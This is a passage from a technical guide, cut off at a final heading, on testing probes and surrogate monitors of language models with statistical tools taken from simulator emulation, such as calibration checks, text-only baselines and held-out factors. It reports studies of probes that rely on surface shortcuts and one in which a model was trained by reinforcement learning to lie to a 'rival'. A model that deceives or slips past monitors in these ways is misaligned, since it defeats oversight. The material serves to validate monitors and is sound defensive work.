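Coverage is the share of observed outputs that fall inside their stated intervals. It should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. Checking coverage can reveal a mixture of very large and very small errors that cancel out in M.

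If M is extreme, the tester can break it down with a pivoted Cholesky decomposition of V. This orders the validation runs, starting with the one whose prediction is most uncertain and then repeatedly choosing the one that is most uncertain given the errors already known. Each decorrelated error is the part of a run's error that the earlier errors did not predict, divided by its remaining standard deviation. The squares of these decorrelated errors add up to M. Large values suggest a wrong variance if they come early in the sequence and a wrong correlation length if they come late.

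### A worked example

To illustrate emulation, Jackson, Vernon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding hormonal crosstalk in Arabidopsis root development via Emulation and History Matching*, use the function 0.1x + cos(x), with a prior expectation of 0, a variance of 0.5 and a correlation length of 1.5. A version with only four training runs is small enough to work by hand. At x = 0, 2, 4 and 6, the function gives 1.000, −0.216, −0.254 and 1.560. The emulator's prediction at x = 1 is a weighted sum of these outputs, with weights t(x)ᵀA⁻¹:

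0.546 × 1.000 + 0.562 × (−0.216) − 0.079 × (−0.254) + 0.013 × 1.560 = 0.465

The correlations between x = 1 and the four training inputs are 0.641, 0.641, 0.018 and practically zero. Multiplying them by the same weights and adding the results gives 0.709. The variance is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.709) = 0.145, and the standard deviation is 0.381. The prediction differs from the true value of 0.640 by 0.175, so the standardised error is 0.175/0.381, or 0.46.

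| x | Observed | Predicted | Standard deviation | Standardised error | Decorrelated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.465 | 0.381 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.690 | −0.459 | 0.378 | −0.61 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

All three observed values lie well inside their 95% intervals. The squared standardised errors add up to 0.60, but M is only 0.44. The emulator predicts a correlation of about −0.5 between the error at x = 3 and the error at either neighbour. Its predictions at 1 and 5 were too low, so we would expect its prediction at 3 to be too high by 0.10. It was too high by 0.23, which leaves 0.13 unexplained, about half the remaining standard deviation of 0.27. If the error at 3 had been the same size but in the other direction, the squared standardised errors would still add up to 0.60, but M would be 1.75.

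For a valid emulator, M has an expected value of 3 and would be 0.44 or less only about 7% of the time. This emulator is therefore probably too cautious, which fits Jackson and colleagues' remark that they deliberately gave their example more uncertainty than such a smooth function needs. With a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.5, the predictions would be identical but the standard deviations would be five times smaller. The standardised errors would be 2.30, −3.05 and 0.58, and only one of the three intervals would contain the observed value. M would be 11.1, a value that a valid emulator would exceed about 1% of the time.

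mogp-emulator's *Example* describes a failure of this kind in a simple climate model that computes ocean temperature from the strength of sunlight. An emulator built on six runs had standardised errors of 0.49, −2.96 and −0.03 at three new inputs. Their squares add up to about 9, but M was 26.6. After a rebuild with all nine runs, three further validation runs gave an M of 6.17. That is still twice the expected value but within the normal range, so the emulator passed.

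Bastos and O'Hagan give an example where only M reveals the problem. Of their emulator's 25 validation runs, 23 fell inside its 95% intervals, and the squared standardised errors summed to 24.4, close to the expected 25, but M was 70.4. The large decorrelated errors came at the end of the sequence, which suggested that the correlation length was too long. The two largest were for inputs in a region where the simulator's output changes quickly and there were few training runs.

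### When the simulator is random

These checks can miss a serious fault if the simulator is random, as a language model normally is. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019), in *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators*, built a poor emulator of a simulator whose average output rises in waves. The emulator smoothed the waves away and treated them as random noise. On 50 validation runs, each at a different input, the standard diagnostics showed nothing clearly wrong, because the emulator overestimated the noise by enough to hide its errors in the mean.

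Baker and colleagues then divided the same number of runs among ten inputs, with five runs at each, so they could compare the emulator's mean and variance with the average and spread of the runs. Two of the ten averages fell outside their 95% intervals, one far outside. At nine of the ten inputs, the spread was smaller than the emulator predicted. They recommend at least ten validation inputs per input variable and four runs at each.

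A forecasting probe can have the same fault. Suppose a model always refuses half of the prompts in a test set and never refuses the other half, and a probe gives every prompt a 50% chance of refusal. If we sample one answer per prompt, the probe looks perfectly calibrated. Sampling several answers per prompt would show that the outcome is fixed for each prompt and that the probe doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

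For a yes-or-no behaviour, the predicted probability p also fixes the variance, at p(1 − p), so the variance needs no separate test. A surrogate that forecasts a distribution of activations needs tests of both its mean and its variance. He and Jiralerspong's forecasts overstate the variance of the target's answers, but the rank correlations between forecast and actual variance were 0.61 to 0.83, so the forecasts are still a fair guide to which prompts produce varied answers. Anyone who repeats the variance comparison with four answers per prompt should divide the sum of squared deviations by three, because dividing by four would make a correct forecast look a third too high.

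### Calibration of probes

Most probes give a score without a standard deviation, so there is nothing to divide their errors by. The tester can instead group cases with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of cases that are positive. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and the points for a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

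ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share positive − average score|

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 cases. For simplicity, all the cases in a group have the same score.

| Range of scores | Cases | Average score | Share positive | Gap | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
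| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.14, or 0.118. The probe is overconfident, since its scores are too close to 0 and 1.

A low ECE doesn't make a probe useful. As *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) points out, a guesser that always gives 50% can have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (0 or 1), avoids this problem because it penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. In the example it is 0.196. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) compares the Brier score with that of a forecaster that always gives the base rate. In the example, the base rate is 40.7% and that forecaster scores 0.241, so the probe improves on it by 19%.

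Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, converts each score to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), and fits two numbers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling is the special case where b is zero and a is 1/T. In the example, a temperature T of 2 makes all the scores nearly match the observed shares. The ECE falls to 0.003, but the Brier score falls only to 0.181, because most of it comes from cases that the probe can't tell apart. The team should fit a and b on different cases from those it uses to measure the result. If data are scarce, it can split them into ten parts and recalibrate each part with values fitted on the other nine, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) does.

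Recalibration does not improve a probe's ranking. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested this on two detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) that wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of harmless inputs chosen to look suspicious. Temperature scaling roughly halved their ECE but did not change their false positive rates at the 0.5 threshold, because it never moves a score across 0.5. At other thresholds, recalibration can change which cases are flagged. In the example, an operator who flags scores above 0.9 would flag 200 cases before recalibration and none after it, unless they adjust the threshold to match the new scores.

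Logistic recalibration is usually a safer choice than temperature scaling. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), temperature scaling sometimes raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.18, while logistic recalibration was consistently competitive.

Published probes differ widely in calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four open models to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. The probes' AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80 on textbook-style questions, which is useful for ranking. But their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341 across all the models and writing styles tested. Logistic recalibration reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible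 method that fits a rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

However, the ECE of 0.135 may overstate the remaining miscalibration. The final test had only 100 cases per condition, sorted into ten groups. If the cases were spread evenly over the groups, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1, because the share of positives among ten cases varies by chance. An ECE from a small test set should therefore be reported with the ECE a calibrated probe would get on the same number of cases, which is easy to simulate.

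Other probes did much better without recalibration. Those in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) had an ECE of at most 0.010. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model acting as a judge had reached the right verdict, minimising the Brier score directly. For six of the judge models, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.093 on held-out cases from the training datasets, but was often higher on an unfamiliar benchmark.

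Good average calibration can also hide large errors in opposite directions. A probe that gives 0.5 to every case has an overall ECE of zero if the true share is 0.8 for long conversations and 0.2 for short ones, and the two are equally common. Bastos and O'Hagan check for this kind of problem by plotting an emulator's errors against each input variable. Someone testing a probe can similarly draw separate reliability diagrams for different lengths, languages or topics. Mishra and colleagues found that for one model, the best threshold on the probe's score ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

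### Sentences from one conversation are not independent tests

A test set of 100 conversations with 30 scored sentences each contains 3,000 predictions, but far less information than 3,000 separate conversations would. If a probe misreads the topic of a conversation, it will probably be wrong about many of its sentences. Suppose that any two errors in the same conversation have a correlation ρ and that different conversations are independent. For m conversations of k sentences, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average is

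effective number = m k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000/15.5, or about 194. If the measured error rate is 10%, the correct 95% interval is about 5.8% to 14.2%. Treating all the sentences as independent would wrongly narrow it to 8.9% to 11.1%.

Scoring more sentences per conversation would hardly help, because at this correlation 100 conversations can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent cases. If the team scored 15 sentences from each of 200 conversations, it would make the same number of predictions but have the equivalent of 375 independent cases. The test data for Kortukov and colleagues' forecasting probes include thousands of labelled sentences, but these come from only 100 prompts per behaviour.

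The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a tester can allow for it by resampling whole conversations. The tester draws 100 conversations at random from the 100 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the error rate from all their sentences. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the rate varies. Mishra and colleagues do the same with medical facts. Each fact appears in their data with a correct and an incorrect answer, and they resample the two together. They also keep both answers on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a team split conversations sentence by sentence, the probe would train on parts of the conversations it is later tested on, and the measured error would probably be too low.

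### Variation between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights, so two probes with the same design and data can make different errors. Kramár and colleagues measured this by training each of their designs from 100 random starting points, or seeds. They compared the probes by a weighted average of their error rates on the test sets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

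For each design, using the seed that did best on the validation data instead of the one in the middle of the validation ranking lowered the test error by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003. The choice of design mattered much more. The middle seed had a test error of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the plain linear probe.

For some of the designs Kramár and colleagues tested, results varied widely between seeds, and the seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they had selected. A team that picked its probe by test error would therefore report a figure that is partly luck. The variation between seeds also makes it hard to rank similar designs. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the probe they selected for further work beat a leading rival only 51% of the time.

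An approver should ask how many seeds the team used to train the probe and which data it used to choose among the results. The approval should cover only the particular trained probe, because retraining with another seed produces a different one. The random starting point matters less for a linear probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, since that problem has a single best solution, but the choice of training examples still affects the probe.

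### What a pass allows

Bastos and O'Hagan accept that no emulator matches its simulator perfectly and that how good it must be depends on its use. mogp-emulator's *Procedure* treats a diagnostic in the outer 5% of either tail as a possible failure and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence of failure. But with enough data, even a trivial error becomes statistically significant. An emulator with many training runs can have tiny errors and still fail because its stated uncertainty is even smaller. Baker and colleagues deal with this by setting a tolerance, such as accepting a standard deviation within 20% of the true one. A team testing a probe could likewise decide before the test how large a calibration gap it will accept, particularly at the scores that would trigger an action.

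If the surrogate fails, the team can add the validation cases to the training data and rebuild the surrogate, but the next test then needs new cases. A probe also needs new test cases if its designers have adjusted it after seeing the test results.

If the surrogate passes these checks, the team can use its scores as probabilities, within the measured error, for the same target model and for inputs collected in the same way as the test set. The scores may be less accurate on other kinds of input. The surrogate may also be responding to something that accompanied the behaviour in the data, such as the style of one dataset, rather than to the behaviour itself, and it could still pass every check in this section.

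## Find out which information the surrogate uses

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples in its training data from the negative ones, which may not be the behaviour. Suppose most of the harmful requests in a dataset are short questions, most of the harmless ones are long instructions, and length agrees with the label in 95% of cases. A probe that measures only length will be right on about 95% of held-out cases from the same dataset, but it will miss every long harmful request that an operator's users send. More training data from the same source would not help.

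*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, where two possible labels agree on every training example. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with an ally could be tracking either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are identical there.

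Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival in every test. Probes trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, which means they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, and the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide it. However, the probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many training examples, and they may only be picking up a copy of the bit from the prompt.

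In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on differently worded system prompts both classified held-out ally conversations without error. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing on ally conversations alone could not have shown which probe to approve.

A team can test the surrogate on examples where the possible explanations for its accuracy would lead to different results. To find them, the team can list the features that tend to accompany the behaviour in its data, such as length, topic, phrasing or dataset of origin, and measure the surrogate's error separately on cases that break the pattern. If the data contains no such cases, the team has to write some.

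### Compare it with a classifier that uses only the text

In the test that takes the least compute, the team trains a simple classifier on word counts, using the same examples and labels as the probe, and compares the two scores. This test doesn't use the target model.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined which information probes use to detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out data from the training datasets, but most classifiers based on word counts also exceeded 95%. On two unfamiliar datasets of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests.

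Similar scores alone don't prove that a probe relies on words, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets, which the harmless training examples did not share. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words.

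Better-chosen training data can make wording less useful as a shortcut. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos) trains probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless and harmful requests that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The text-only classifiers used single words, word pairs, short character sequences, or prompt length. Character sequences did best, with an AUROC of 0.728, while length was close to guessing at 0.508.

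Tsatsos tested the probes and text classifiers on types of XSTest prompt that they had not been trained on, then on prompts from a separate collection, OR-Bench. The table gives each probe's AUROC and its lead over the best text classifier.

| Target model | Probe, XSTest | Lead | Probe, OR-Bench | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
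| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use information beyond the wording. On OR-Bench, their lead over a text classifier nearly vanishes for Llama and shrinks by about two-thirds for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the largest model's probe keeps all of it. Even that probe, at its default threshold, flagged 29% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, although none of the four probes flagged more than 3% of ordinary instructions. A probe that beats a text classifier by a wide margin therefore uses more than wording, but may still be influenced by it.

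Probes can also do well when a query's wording is deliberately misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a query needs. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for text-based classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings rather than word counts. An approver should ask for results on this kind of test set, because on an easy one the text classifier may score so high that the probe can hardly beat it.

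### Control tasks, floors and ceilings

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, using the activations only to recognise the input. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained a probe to predict it wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, the target model can't have computed them, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, we can learn little about the model from a high score on the real task.

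For a monitor that scores whole conversations, one could assign the random labels to topics instead. If the probe can predict these labels for new conversations with 95% accuracy, it could do about as well on any behaviour that occurs mainly in certain topics.

Giving every conversation its own random label would be less informative, because it only tests whether the probe can memorise its training set, which linear probes usually can. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, and Tsatsos trained on 450 prompts. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels exactly, so a perfect score on the training data doesn't show that it has found a real pattern.

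Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes putting every probe score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs, such as word counts, can already achieve. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. Then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model must infer how much their true effects differ, which the input does not state. A probe for the total weight explained 64% of its variance on familiar data but only 40% after a distribution shift. The floor, which used only the stated measurement errors, rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was therefore

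before the shift: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

after the shift: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The activations were as informative as before, relative to what one could learn from the new data. This helps with diagnosis because it means a better probe could have improved the predictions very little. An operator still has to deal with the larger error.

Garg also calculated floors for several well-known probes of language models and of a model trained on the board game Othello. R² is the share of variance explained.

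| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as own, opponent's or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
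| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | Accuracy | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The probes predicted user attributes with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98, but counting words does about as well. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so they can't show whether the model represents the attributes. The truth probes are more convincing. A text classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99 within the number comparisons because the wording reveals the answer, but on translations it fell to chance and the probes did not.

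For most language model probes, nobody knows the ceiling, which is the score a perfect predictor would get, and Garg sets it to 1. For forecasts, we can estimate the ceiling from the noise in the labels. Suppose the labels have a variance of 0.06, of which 0.015 comes from sampling a limited number of completions. Even a perfect forecaster would then have an R² of only 1 − 0.015/0.06 = 0.75. If a text classifier scores 0.45 and a probe scores 0.60, the probe recovers half of the available improvement (0.15 of 0.30).

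### Change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes

None of these comparisons shows whether the target model uses the information the probe picks up. To find out, an experimenter has to change that information inside the model and watch the output. This takes more work because it requires new runs of the model and usually some idea of how it performs the task.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such experiments lead to better predictions. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, including on prompts unlike those used to build the predictor. In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research found that models solve this with two internal checks, one for each bound,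 and answer yes if the price passes both. Huang and colleagues call internal quantities like these causal variables.

They located the variables with interchange interventions. Take one prompt where the price is within the bounds and a second where it is too high. The experimenter runs the model on both, copies the part of the activation thought to hold the upper-bound check from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If that part really holds the check, the answer should change from yes to no. With r as the activation in the first run and s as the activation in the second, the new activation is

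r − QᵀQr + QᵀQs

where the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula replaces the part of r that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Huang and colleagues learned Q from 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, adjusting it until the swaps had the predicted effects. For PriceTag, a single direction was enough for each check.

They used the causal variables to predict correctness in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, can be illustrated with another of their tasks, naming the country a city is in. Suppose the model answers "Peru" for a new city, and nobody has checked the answer. The experimenter copies the country variable from this run into several runs on other cities, all of which the model is known to have answered correctly. If the model computed the new answer in its usual way, these runs should now output "Peru"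 too. The score is the share of runs that do, and a high score suggests that the new answer is right.

Value probing needs no extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the value of a causal variable, such as whether a check succeeded, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the activation lies between the usual values, the confidence is low and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

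The other three tasks were to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and to obey an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books. For each of the five tasks, Huang and colleagues made two changes to the prompts that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate. The table gives the AUROC after each change, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Output confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, and the table shows the result for whichever of four versions did best.

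| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Probe on causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | **0.856** |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | **0.875** |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | **0.997** |
| Names, rephrased | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | **0.815** |
| Countries, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | **0.939** |
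| Countries, other examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | **0.931** |
| MMLU, other option labels | 0.761 | **0.784** | **0.784** | 0.765 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | **0.810** |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | **0.931** | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | **0.772** |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907, so a team that compared them on held-out data would have picked the probe. When a lira sign replaced the dollar sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856.

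Training a probe on the right variables was not enough. The probe on PriceTag's causal variables also fell from 0.955 to 0.693. A probe trained to predict correctness can use anything that correlates with correct answers in its training data, even when its input comes from causal variables. Counterfactual simulation instead tests whether the variable still has its usual effect.

Output confidence can become less useful when errors become more common. In the country task, the prompt begins with examples from one country. When the examples came from Suriname instead of Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. The AUROC of the best version of output confidence fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

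The approach has serious limits. It depends on knowing how the model solves the task, and all five tasks are narrow. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out answers about law or algebra. On familiar MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for plain output confidence. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model decides to deceive a user. Each prediction also takes several extra runs of the target model, which removes much of the reason for having a surrogate. The experiments varied the prompts but not the task, so they don't show what happens when the model starts solving a task in a new way.

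### A probe that follows the answers without driving them

Interventions can also show that a probe that tracks a behaviour well has found something with little effect on it. Ghosh (2026) gives an example in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models accepted as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Probes trained to recognise true statements shifted in the same direction, which on its own would suggest that the persona changes the models' answers by changing what they represent as true.

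Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower the share to about 57%. The scores of a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

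The result rules out the idea that the answer depends mainly on the direction the probe found. It does not rule out every role for a representation of truth, because a model may hold the same information in several places and the experiment removed only one direction. The probes were all linear, and Ghosh is less sure about the mechanism than about the effect.

The probe's shift may still reflect something real about the persona. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares falsehoods that people of an era believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. Truth probes consistently gave the believed falsehoods higher truth scores. A probe trained to separate the two kinds of falsehood pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, so the truth probes were not just detecting what the persona would say. Together, the two studies suggest that a persona changes both the truth reading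 and the answer, largely through different mechanisms. An operator who uses the reading to catch lies is relying on those mechanisms continuing to have matching effects.

### Does a reliable indicator have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answer can reliably predict what it will do. A feature that merely accompanies the behaviour can stop doing so on new inputs, as the last-token probe's worse performance on PriceTag suggests. If the model still relies on a feature, changing that feature should change the behaviour too. A causal feature would therefore also be harder to evade, since a user who found a way to suppress it would tend to suppress the behaviour as well.

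A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because the air pressure that moves its needle also affects the weather. An internal feature could be just as useful if it shares a stable common cause with the behaviour. Smith and colleagues allow for this when they discuss what would make deception easy to detect. The simplest case would be a feature that must be active whenever the model deceives, and they note that it could be either a cause of the deception or a side product. A detector would work in both cases, because the model could not deceive without the feature being active.

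Huang and colleagues also found that some features in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. In PriceTag, for example, the answer depends on the price, but a model that reads the price correctly can still compare it wrongly with the bounds, so a correct reading doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

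It would be unreasonable to reject every probe that lacks evidence that the information it uses helps cause the behaviour, because for behaviours like deception that would currently mean rejecting nearly all of them. Engineers also trust emulators without asking whether they work like the simulator inside. However, they can test an emulator throughout the range of inputs where it will be used, and nobody can do this for a probe. Causal evidence gives some reason to expect that a probe will keep working on prompts that no one has tried. Without that evidence, approval should cover only the kinds of input on which the team has seen the probe work, including cases where wording, topic and length would lead to the wrong prediction.

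## Test on inputs ever further from the training data

A team that approves a probe only for the kinds of input it has tested needs to choose those kinds carefully. Engineers who build emulators plan their runs in advance, and some of that planning also applies to probes.

### How emulator builders plan their runs

The engineer wants runs spread evenly over the box of possible inputs, so that no input is far from a training run. A grid would do this, but it takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs to cover just five values for each of six inputs. A grid is also wasteful if only one input matters, because all those runs try only five different values of it.

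A Latin hypercube avoids this waste. To plan n runs, the engineer divides the range of each input into n equal intervals and chooses the runs so that each interval contains exactly one run. The engineer can do this by shuffling the numbers 1 to n separately for each input. With two inputs and four runs, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 1, 4, 2 give runs in the cells (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 2). Some shuffles cover the inputs poorly, such as one that puts every run on the diagonal, so software usually generates many and keeps the one whose closest pair of runs is furthest apart. Statisticians call such plans space-filling designs.

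Loeppky, Sacks and Welch gave reasons in 2009 for the usual rule of ten runs per input, which makes 60 runs for six inputs. But the number an engineer needs depends on how strongly the output responds to all the inputs combined, and on whether a few inputs account for most of that response.

Neither tool transfers directly to text, because prompts don't form a box. A tester could draw a box around the activations instead, but most points in it probably correspond to no prompt. Under the rule of ten, a layer with 4,096 numbers would need 40,960 texts, but short English questions alone could meet that count, leaving long prompts and other languages untested.

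### Hold out whole levels of named factors

Testers can vary the inputs deliberately if they describe each text by a few named factors, such as its length, number of turns, language, topic and source. Each factor has levels; length, for example, can be short, medium or long. A random split puts every level into both the training and the test data, so it tests the probe only on familiar levels. To see how the probe does on an unfamiliar level, testers have to remove that whole level from the training data, retrain the probe, and test it on the removed texts.

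Suppose a team varies five factors: three lengths, two settings for the number of turns, four languages, five topics and four sources. Holding out each level of each factor in turn takes 18 retrainings, which is practical for a small probe once the team has stored the activations. A probe may still work on long prompts and on Welsh prompts but fail on long Welsh prompts. There are 480 combinations of levels, too many to test them all, but 20 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of levels from different factors.

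These tests only measure how well a training recipe copes when one level of a factor is missing from the training data, whereas the final probe will normally train on all levels. If all the Welsh texts come from one source, removing Welsh also removes that source, and the tester can't tell which of the two caused a failure. The list also contains only factors that someone thought of. Holding out a whole source helps, because a new source differs from the others in many ways that nobody has listed.

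### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Weather forecasting provides a good example of such an experiment. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network trained on a reconstruction of past weather. Such networks do the same job as an emulator, running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional weather simulators.

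Sun and colleagues trained the network on five versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

- the full record
- the record without strong cyclones, which leaves out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (roughly Category 3 and above)
- a record of the same reduced size, thinned at random but with all the strong cyclones kept
- the record without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific
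- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version from different random starting points and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained without any strong cyclones predicted ordinary weather, the paths of cyclones and the strength of weak cyclones about as well as the others, but they failed on the Category 5 storms. The pressure in such a storm falls below 970 hectopascals, but their forecasts barely went below 980. If the pressure had already fallen below 988 when a forecast started, they predicted that the storm would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm, with no sign of error. Networks trained on a randomly thinned record did about as well as those trained on the full one, so the failure didn't come from having a quarter less data.

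A team that looked only at the usual scores would have approved these networks. The preprint of the same title (2024) lists among its main findings that the failure does not show up in either the global average of forecast skill or skill on weaker cyclones.

Networks trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean did much better. They forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full record. All the training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the fact that heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while a different process drives the other storms. The networks could apply what they had learned about strong tropical cyclones to another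 ocean, but they could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to stronger ones or from one kind of storm to another.

Checking whether the forecasts looked physically sensible would not have exposed the bad networks either. Wind and pressure should balance near the centre of a cyclone, but they did not, even in forecasts from the networks trained on the full record.

The study covers one network and one kind of extreme weather, but its design is easy to copy for a probe and would take far less compute. A team would remove the most serious attacks from the probe's training data, retrain the probe from several starting points, and count how many of those attacks it misses. The team would also train a control probe on a random subset of the original data, equal in size to the reduced set, to avoid mistaking the effect of having less data for a failure to generalise.

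### Five steps away from the training data

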